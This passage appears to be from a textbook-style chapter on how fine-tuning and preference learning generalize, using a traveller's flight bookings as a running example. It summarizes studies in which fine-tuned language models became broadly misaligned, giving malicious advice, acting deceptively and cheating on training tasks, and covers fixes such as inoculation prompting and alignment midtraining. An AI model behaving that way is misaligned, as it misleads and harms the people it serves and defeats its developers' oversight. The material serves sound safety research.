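Here *w* is the feature's weight after pretraining, and *c*, λ and γ depend on the size of each layer's initial values. Let *c* be 1 and λ and γ be zero. If pretraining gave stops a weight of 3 and departure time a weight of zero, *r* is 8.3 for stops and 4 for time. "Nonstop" then gets 0.68 of the point and "morning" gets 0.32, so the network books the nonstop evening flight. If λ is −1 instead, *r* equals γ² for both features, pretraining makes no difference, and the two flights tie.

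Because the formula squares *w*, a pretrained weight of −3 has the same effect as a weight of 3. Pretraining on travellers who love stops would therefore prepare this network for Ana just as well as pretraining on travellers who hate them. In effect, pretraining biases the network about which features are relevant, and the network learns from Ana's choices whether she likes or dislikes them. Scoring flights with the network before fine-tuning wouldn't reveal this bias, because every score would be zero.

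### Insecure code and its controls

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with security flaws and never mentioned them. The model then advocated enslaving humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

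The test used open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the questions, rising to 65% when their wording resembled a coding task. Two control datasets helped show what caused the change.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Result on ordinary questions |
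|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, without a warning | Broad misalignment |
| Secure | Help with the same tasks | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same insecure code | No broad misalignment |

The secure control shows that fine-tuning on code does not always have this effect. The educational control is more informative because the assistant's answers are identical to those in the insecure dataset, so what the model learned from them depended on why the user wanted the code.

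The model learned to write insecure code, as trained, but it also did many things it wasn't trained to do. This isn't goal misgeneralization in the sense used in the previous section, because the training answers were themselves bad.

The rates are less reliable than the contrast between the datasets. Researchers usually have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and count the answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the rates depend on that model, the thresholds and the small set of questions. They tested 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

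### Old names for birds

Harmless examples can have equally broad effects. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. After three passes, the model often behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century. Asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

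Other narrow datasets had similar effects. A model that learned to use the former German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model that learned to name only Israeli dishes began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

The examples in the first experiment don't distinguish between using old bird names and living in the nineteenth century. A person who read them without context might well draw the same conclusion as the model. But the company that fine-tuned the model may only have wanted it to use old bird names.

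### The Bayesian reading

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are three hypotheses about the assistant, with the invented prior probabilities below, and that a modern assistant would give an old bird name one time in a hundred.

| Hypothesis about the assistant | Prior | Probability of ten old names in a row | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern in every way | Almost 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
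| Lives in the nineteenth century | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Modern, except about birds | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

Ten examples are enough to practically rule out the modern assistant. But even ten thousand would not change the odds between the other two hypotheses, which stay at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a nineteenth-century writer over someone who is modern on every subject except birds. The model generalizes broadly because its pretraining text contained many writers of the first kind and presumably none of the second.

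*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same idea to AI assistants in general. On this account, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably not a competent and ethical programmer, and may be malicious, while someone who supplies flawed code for a security class is just being helpful. The paper compares this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

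This reading accounts for the educational control, but that result was already known. A better test is to change the model's assumptions beforehand, keep the examples the same, and see whether it generalizes differently. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did something close to this with models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become broadly misaligned as a result. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), training on documents that broke the conceptual link between such cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the broader misalignment.

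In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data of a small model they built from scratch. They used artificial tasks with two acceptable kinds of answer, such as the first or the last step of a sequence. After pretraining the model on both kinds, they trained it to give the first kind everywhere, then the second kind in one narrow setting. Including more of the second kind in pretraining made it spread further beyond that setting when the task was hard, as the Bayesian reading predicts, but made hardly any difference when the task was easy. The result only partly supports that reading, and nothing in the artificial tasks corresponds to a character.

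### How easily broad and narrow solutions are learned

The weak point of the Bayesian reading is the prior. If our only evidence that the model preferred the broad explanation is that it generalized broadly, then saying that this explanation had a higher prior just restates the result.

One solution is to measure the prior separately. Betley, Cocola and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues on models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. At the same level of training performance, a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed a larger parameter norm than one that misbehaved broadly. The norm measures the overall size of the numbers that training adds to the network, so if training favours small changes, it will favour the broad solution. Dubiński and colleagues cite a related result by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the two solutions have distinct representations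 inside the network and that fine-tuning reaches the broad one by default.

With these measurements, researchers can define "more likely beforehand" without relying on which solution the model learned. But they have to train both solutions to compare them, so the method can't yet reveal a generalization that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't explain why the broad solution needs a smaller change. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves the model with a representation of nineteenth-century speakers but none of people who are old-fashioned only about birds. They call this speculation, and say that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it.

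In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to profess unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became broadly misaligned. When *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, repeated the test, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. Another group had found a rate of 4.0% with insecure code. Tan and colleagues propose that the model perceives malicious intent even in these harmless examples. Perhaps people who profess such tastes online are often trolls, but nobody has shown this, and an explanation that can attribute malice to harmless data after the fact would be hard to refute.

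Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival account that does make predictions in advance. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on prompts whose activity had been closer to the training average, with a rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that the researchers simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

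Format mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. Askin and colleagues similarly found that bad behaviour spread more readily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. For example, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was more likely to become a bad financial tutor than a bad summarizer of medical texts.

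These findings count against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character who is equally evil about everything, but they are compatible with an unwritten prior. Pretraining largely determines which prompts the model represents as similar, so the distance between prompts may measure part of that prior. A company that wants to know how three bookings will change its model can measure this distance before fine-tuning, which makes it more useful to the company than a plausible story about characters.

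### Changing expectations with documents

If a model's assumptions come from pretraining, developers could try to improve them by adding suitable text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models' training data differed only in its text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced a dilemma and chose well or badly.

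They then described dilemmas to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. They had written documents about only some of these dilemmas.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, dilemmas covered by documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
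| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to new dilemmas, while the bad ones had a small effect that did not. The advantage of the good examples persisted after fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

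OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this in a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model learns from selected documents. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, mostly on mathematics and code, and none had any safety training.

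On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. The pattern disappeared on tests less like the documents. In ordinary conversation, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, on tasks such as coding problems that were impossible to solve without cheating, the copies did not differ significantly on average. Reasoning training affected the scores more than the documents did.

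The timing of the documents probably isn't the whole explanation, since Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added only in the last tenth of the original model's training. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that a different kind of document might work better. A simpler possibility is that the documents mainly teach a model what an AI would choose when a dilemma is described to it. Tice and colleagues' questions test almost exactly that, but a model fixing a program at the end of a long task is given no such description.

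The kind of character in the documents may also matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, with no AI in them. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. In further experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones resembled the assistant.

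### Documents against examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) sets up almost exactly the same problem as Ana's flights. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, where a dispatcher could follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. One version was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on text about dispatchers who minimize cost. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

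When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with both motives, so the difference came from the background documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the two motives conflicted and the right answer went against the documents. The first version now followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign that midtraining is brittle. But a Bayesian learner would do much the same, because only these 164 examples could distinguish the two motives, and they all supported the same one. Developers, however, may not know that their training data contain such examples.

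Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model updates its beliefs about a single character. The model that had largely stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Documents also did less to teach rules that the examples never demonstrated, at best raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. In a different model, the documents' effect on its choices shrank from 34 percentage points to 8 when reinforcement learning replaced imitation. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, but they agree with OpenAI's finding that later training can outweigh the documents' effect.

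### Stating a reason during training

Developers can change what the training examples imply instead of changing the model's assumptions. In one method, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune the model with an added instruction to display the trait they don't want it to learn, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In their simplest demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions where every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two traits were perfectly confounded. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization.

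Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To test this, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these arbitrary associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. This is good evidence that what a model learns from an example depends on what it already knows.

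Inoculation also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples greatly reduced broad misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar instruction that mentioned no flaw didn't have this effect. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported reductions of 75% to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning. They add that inoculation is unreliable when the instruction can't make the model show the trait, and that it can also suppress wanted traits.

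For Ana, the equivalent would be to add "Book a morning flight" to each training request, so that the model had only "nonstop" left to learn. Adding "Book a nonstop flight" would work equally well for teaching "morning" instead. Inoculation can therefore separate confounded traits, but only if the designer already knows which one the model should learn.

### Fixes that work only in some contexts

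Dubiński and colleagues found that after several fixes for emergent misalignment, the misalignment remains when a prompt resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

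They obtained similar results with insecure code:

- **Mixing in good examples.** With 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%.
- **Training on good examples afterwards.** After 10,000 helpful conversations, misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. With the Python format, they were about ten times as common, though still only 0.4%.
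- **Giving an educational reason.** GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset had near-zero rates on the standard questions, as in the original study. When the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.
- **Inoculation.** After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking. These had no such effect on the original model.

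The Bayesian reading explains the first two cases well. Insecure code is evidence against an assistant that is always good, and helpful conversations are evidence against one that is always bad. An assistant that is bad only in contexts resembling code fits both kinds of data. In those contexts the model still misbehaved in many ways, so the fixes had limited the contexts in which it misbehaved but not the range of its misbehaviour.

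Some training conditions made misaligned answers less common. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under its inoculation instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

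Surface features of the data can also make a fix look better than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but that this apparent recovery was largely due to differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Someone who knew about the poisonous fish recipes could think to ask about a fishing trip, but an evaluator with only the finished model and the standard questions would see a rate of zero.

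## Telling the learner which features matter

A designer can try to state the missing assumption outright instead of relying on what a network absorbed in pretraining. Background documents can shift a model's expectations, but nobody can directly inspect what the model learned from them. For Ana's fourth trip, one sentence would be enough: "Between flights at the same price, only the number of stops matters to her." Researchers have tried to supply such knowledge as numbers in a reward function, instructions in ordinary language, features suggested by a language model, and sets of background assumptions for people to judge.

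### A written reward function as evidence

The oldest method is to write the reward function by hand. The designer picks some features and gives each a weight. Any feature the designer forgets gets a weight of zero, as if they had decided it didn't matter.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate the danger with Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava. When the robot meets some, a program that takes her reward function literally drives straight through it. They propose treating the function as evidence about what Alice wants, valid only for the situations she had in mind:

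1. Work out how the robot would behave in Alice's training environment with the weights she wrote. Let *φ* be the average amount of each feature that this behaviour collects.
2. Assume that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in that environment. If Alice's true weights are *w*, the probability that she writes these particular ones is proportional to exp(β*w*·*φ*), where *w*·*φ* is the score of the behaviour under her true weights and β measures her skill as a designer.
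3. Use Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible *w*.
4. Choose the route whose worst score, over a sample of probable weights, is highest.

The training environment has no lava, so the amount of lava in *φ* is zero and its weight drops out of step 2. Alice's function therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the cautious planner in step 4 goes around it. In simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava far less often than the literal one. It also handled features that were confounded in training. In one test, two sensors always gave matching readings during training, but one then classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors classified correctly.

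Suppose a designer gives nonstop flights one point and morning flights none, thinking only of choices like the three in Ana's record. The flight she took has both features, so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give it the same score, and inverse reward design treats them as equally likely. On the fourth trip each flight has a worst score of zero, so the program doesn't favor either. That is sensible if the designer chose "nonstop" arbitrarily, but if they chose it because Ana had told them she hates changing planes, the method discards the fact that would have decided between the flights.

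A designer can restore some of this information by considering more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then treats these functions as observations of one true reward function. A function written for a choice between a nonstop evening flight and a one-stop morning flight would distinguish the two hypotheses, but the designer has to think of that choice.

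Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two further limits. Cautious planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. The candidate reward functions must also include the true one or something close to it. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants.

### What a traveller's wording reveals

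Inverse reward design ignores which of several equivalent functions the designer chose to write. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) infer preferences from that kind of choice, in a setting very close to Ana's. Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive one available. The booking alone fits a preference for either JetBlue or expensive flights. But the traveller said "JetBlue" and not "the expensive one", so they probably care about the airline.

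In their model, the probability that someone with a given reward function produces a given sentence is

α P(sentence | the flight they want now) + (1 − α) P(sentence | their preferences in general)

The first term covers words chosen to pick out a flight from the current list, and the second covers words that describe the traveller's tastes. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5.

They collected 2,568 messages from pairs of people playing a booking game. One player received weights for eight features of flights, such as airline and price, and described the flight they wanted from a list of three. The full model learned from these messages to pick the best flight from new lists of three 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It scored 57.8% with only the second term and 52.8% with only the first. A program given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about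 the rest, would have scored 60.2%.

The wording of people's messages helped the learner most when it had seen only one or two. People kept mentioning the same prominent features, while each new flight they picked gave some evidence about all eight.

But a traveller who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be using the name to identify a flight. Ana's "the nonstop one, please" is ambiguous in the same way, especially if the website prints "nonstop" in large letters. The players also knew their weights exactly because the researchers had supplied them, while Ana may never have thought about hers.

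### Masked IRL

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to train a robot that learns how to act from demonstrations and what matters from language. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Its input at each moment is 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for the gripper's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. When someone demonstrates a path and says "Stay away from the laptop", most of these numbers are irrelevant, but a network trained on a few paths may learn to rely on any of them.

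GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and returns a relevance mask *m*, which has a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. Training then minimizes

*L*(demonstrations) + λ *L*(mask)

The first part is large when the demonstrated paths would be improbable under the learned reward function, according to the noisy-choice formula applied to whole paths. The second part, the masking loss, is the average over demonstrations of

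Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) | *r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − *r*(*s* | ℓ) |

- ***r*(*s* | ℓ)** is the reward that the network gives to state *s* under instruction ℓ.
- ***s*⁽ʲ⁾** is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its *j*th number, so the difference between the bars is how much the reward reacts to that number.
- **1 − *m*ⱼ** is 1 for irrelevant numbers and 0 for relevant ones, so only reactions to irrelevant numbers add to the loss.
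- **λ** sets how much the mask counts against the demonstrations. It was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real arm.

A simpler method would replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros before they reach the network. But if the mask wrongly removes a relevant number, the network cannot recover it. A penalty only discourages the network from using masked numbers, and demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

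The simulated preferences concerned five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one in which nothing matters. Hwang and colleagues tested how often the learned reward function picked the better of two new paths. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that gave the network the instruction but no mask, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Deleting the irrelevant numbers also beat the earlier method when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations. The penalty kept most of its advantage with GPT-4o's masks.

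We can read a mask as a determination rule that two states have the same reward if they agree on every number marked 1. Keeping an irrelevant number only makes the learner need more examples, but dropping a relevant one makes the rule false. Hwang and colleagues measured both kinds of error.

| Instruction | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept | Share of kept numbers that were relevant |
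|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 100% | 79% |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 91% | 53% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 88% | 71% |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o's rules were true but weaker than they could have been. To clarify an ambiguous instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path detoured around the laptop, "Stay away" probably meant to stay away from the laptop. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher success rate on new preferences than the earlier method with ambiguous ones. This test covered only six preferences with one relevant feature each. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and that choice inflates the result somewhat.

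On the real arm, two experts guided the gripper by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The gap in quality between the paths Masked IRL chose and the best available paths was 44.8% smaller than the earlier method's gap, or 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

The penalty would not protect Ana from a wrong mask. The program gives a flight *a* points for being nonstop and *b* points for leaving in the morning, and masking the departure time adds a penalty proportional to the size of *b*. The fit to Ana's record depends only on *a* + *b*, so training moves all the points to *a*, and the program books the nonstop evening flight. If the language model masks stops by mistake, training moves all the points to *b* and fits her record just as well. Demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mask only if they include a distinguishing case, such as Ana picking a nonstop evening flight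 over a one-stop morning flight. After a few such choices, the penalized program could raise *a* again, but a program that had deleted the number of stops could not.

### Asking a language model for the features

Masked IRL still needs someone to give an instruction. OPEN, a system that Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, needs only a description of the subject, such as recommending news articles:

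1. GPT-4 lists ten features that are likely to matter and ranks them.
2. The ranking becomes a prior. Each feature's weight gets a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, with its spread multiplied by 1.2 − 0.12*i*, where *i* is the feature's place in the ranking.
3. The program picks the comparison between two options whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and GPT-4 puts this into words.
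4. Bayes' rule and the noisy-choice formula update the weights, and the program picks its next question.

Because the distributions are centred on zero, this prior reflects GPT-4's ranking of which features matter, but not whether people like them. That ranking could still decide Ana's fourth trip. Her record constrains only *a* + *b*, so the expected values of *a* and *b* are proportional to the squares of their spreads. If *i* starts at zero, with stops ranked first and departure time second, stops get 55% of the credit. If departure time is ranked last, stops get 99%. If the rankings of stops and departure time were reversed, the program would favour the morning flight. OPEN can reduce this risk by asking questions, and it looks for questions like a choice between these two flights.

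Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people for each version of the system. After five minutes of questions, the program had to predict which of two New York Times articles a person would choose. OPEN improved faster than versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions or made the predictions by itself. The participants also ranked the ten features, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly, partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next, and people find that harder to state.

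Later systems try to improve on OPEN's fixed list of invented features. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUIDE* that features a language model thinks up may not predict real decisions. Their system, which recommends investments, takes its starting assumptions from a national survey of investors. It states each pattern it finds in an English sentence, for example that cryptocurrency owners tend to tolerate risk, and a developer can accept, edit or delete the sentence. It can also add new features during a conversation. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one question, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% below OPEN's.

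These figures come from five investors simulated by a language model, and GUIDE ran on a stronger model than the one the researchers used for OPEN. The survey may also have contributed less than the comparison suggests, because including its patterns hardly changed how quickly regret fell in versions of GUIDE that couldn't add features. The large gains for three of the five investors appeared when the system could discover features as it went along.

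How a program stores its beliefs also matters. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tries two formats for household-style assistants that may ask a clarifying question: probabilities for complete profiles of a user, and independent probabilities for single preferences. Only the first can represent what Ana's record shows. Storing 62.5% for "avoids stops" and 37.5% for "wants mornings" as independent beliefs implies a 23% chance that neither is true, in which case her choices would make no sense.

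*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the best evidence from real people. It starts with a network that represents each option by 4,096 numbers, far too many to learn weights for from 20 choices. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of many options and condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The program then learns weights for only these ten. In preregistered studies with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten unnamed dimensions from a standard statistical method did about as well as the named ones for films but worse for dilemmas.

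After each choice, some participants also saw a written statement of what the program had inferred and could correct it. Choosing a level from "skip" to "love" for each inference raised accuracy by a further 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Confirming or removing inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas and nothing for films, but the people choosing films still clearly preferred the summaries based on their confirmations.

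### Judging the assumptions instead of the answers

GUIDE's developers review a few dozen words at a time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a far more ambitious version of the same idea, called "learning the prior", in which people judge all the background assumptions that a learner uses. Beth Barnes explains a simplified form in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, with an example about dogs. Every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". People who have never heard of huskies would still find it more plausible that the word refers to a kind of dog. The procedure tries to make the network generalize as they would:

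1. Search for the background text *Z* that maximizes log P(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*). The first term is how plausible people find *Z*. The second is how well someone who accepted *Z* would predict the label *y* of each labelled photo *x*.
2. Give the winning text to people, who use it to label a random sample of the new photos.
3. Train a network to imitate their labels, and use it on the rest of the new photos.

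In the first step, networks also learn to imitate people's judgements, since nobody could make enough judgements by hand. The final network only handles photos from the same source as its training examples, so its own inductive bias matters much less.

For Ana, this would rule out "nonstop until New Year and one-stop afterwards", which fits her record but strikes people as absurd. It would help less in deciding between stops and mornings. If people think stops are more plausible by five to three, the search will pick stops, but that choice will be no better founded than their judgment. The method is meant for data that nobody has time to read, such as the bookings of a million travellers, where *Z* could summarize patterns that no one had noticed.

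Barnes calls it more a research proposal than an algorithm. *Z* is hard to find because training methods that make small numerical adjustments don't apply to text, and much of what a network has learned may not be expressible in words. *Z* could instead be a network with notes on what its parts do, but the notes would have to be accurate. A part that detects snow but is labelled "detects huskies" would perform perfectly on the training photos. The hope is that people who saw how the parts were connected would find it implausible that a husky detector takes no input from parts that detect ears, tails or coats.

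A critical review, *notes on learning the prior*, focuses on how people could judge a *Z* as long as a library. If it contains 1,000 independent claims and people are 99% sure of each, the probability that all are true is about 0.00004. Real claims depend on each other, so people would also have to know how they are related, and checking a few at a time is not enough. The review proves this with a four-sided die, but the same argument works with four equally likely flights. Suppose the first and second are nonstop, the first and third leave in the morning, and the second and third are cheap. Any two of these features occur together in exactly one flight, but no flight has all three. If only the first flight were cheap, each pair would still occur together in exactly one flight, but the first flight would have all three features.

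Barnes's version weakens this objection by asking people which of two texts is more plausible, so nobody has to assign a number to either. This works well when the texts differ in a sentence or two, but helps little when a small change in one place alters what many other claims imply.

The review also reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on the problem with others, suspects *Z* would end up being little more than the weights of an ordinary trained network. The proposal would then become a problem of interpreting networks, because people would need tools to understand those weights. Even with a perfect *Z*, the final network, which imitates people's labels, might have learned to pursue some other goal that happened to require good imitation.

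### Can anyone name what matters?

People can't list everything that matters to them. Alice forgot lava, and Ana might not think to mention that she won't land in a strange city at three in the morning. But the list doesn't have to be short or carefully chosen. If only three features matter, lengthening the list from 20 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles the number of examples needed, and a language model can easily suggest 1,000 candidates. A long list doesn't help with features that are missing from it or that never vary in the data. In those cases, the program can at least detect that a situation is new, as inverse reward design does, and ask. If it instead refused everything unfamiliar, Ana would miss out on a free upgrade.

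A feature's name also helps only if the learner knows what it refers to. Airlines call a flight "direct" if it keeps the same flight number, even when it lands on the way, so a program told that Ana wants direct flights could book her one with a stop. In Masked IRL, the researchers did part of the interpretation themselves, using the prompt to tell GPT-4o that distance from a person means horizontal distance and to help it work out which numbers show that the mug is upright. Examples can also establish what a name means. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, for instance, fits each named dimension to a language model's judgements of many options. Examples of "morning" could still be confounded with "nonstop", but they don't have to come from Ana, so a designer can take them from any timetable and include plenty of morning flights with stops.

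The third worry is that a language model may pick out the features that matter to a typical traveller rather than to the person it is helping. One participant in Handa and colleagues' study, whom GPT-4 had questioned without OPEN's Bayesian machinery, complained that the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda". The natural remedy is to treat the model's suggestions as a prior that a person's choices can correct. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that such suggestions help on average, with real people and as few as 20 choices, but they could still fit Ana poorly. Her approval of a summary would not show that it was right, since people readily endorsed summaries of their taste in films even though the summaries did not improve predictions. Her choice between a nonstop evening flight and a one-stop morning flight would be much better evidence.

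## Checking what the learner assumes

Ana's fourth choice would be evidence about what she wants and would also test the learner's assumptions. If the number of stops determines her choice, she either always takes the nonstop flight or never does. She took it on her first trip, so taking the one-stop morning flight on her fourth would refute that rule. If she takes the nonstop evening flight instead, her first and fourth trips together would refute the rival rule that departure time determines her choice.

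Her choice is consistent with the other rule but doesn't prove it. Even if she avoids the stop this time, she might accept one on her fifth trip because the nonstop flight leaves at five in the morning.

### Counting violations

A determination rule makes a claim about pairs of cases, so a test of the rule should sample pairs. Call a pair matched if both cases agree on the features that supposedly determine the outcome, and call a matched pair a violation if its outcomes differ. One violation refutes the rule as stated, though it doesn't show which feature the rule left out. No finite number of matched pairs can prove the rule, but a clean sample can limit how often it fails. Suppose a booking company draws 300 matched pairs, independently and at random, and finds no violation:

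1. Let *v* be the share of all matched pairs that are violations.
2. The probability that 300 random pairs contain no violation is (1 − *v*)³⁰⁰.
3. If *v* is 1%, this probability is 0.049, and if *v* is larger, it is smaller still.
4. The company can therefore be 95% confident that *v* is below about 1%.

For other large samples, the limit is about three divided by the number of pairs. If the company first picks a value of the determining features and then picks two cases that share it, *v* is one minus Davies's uniformity.

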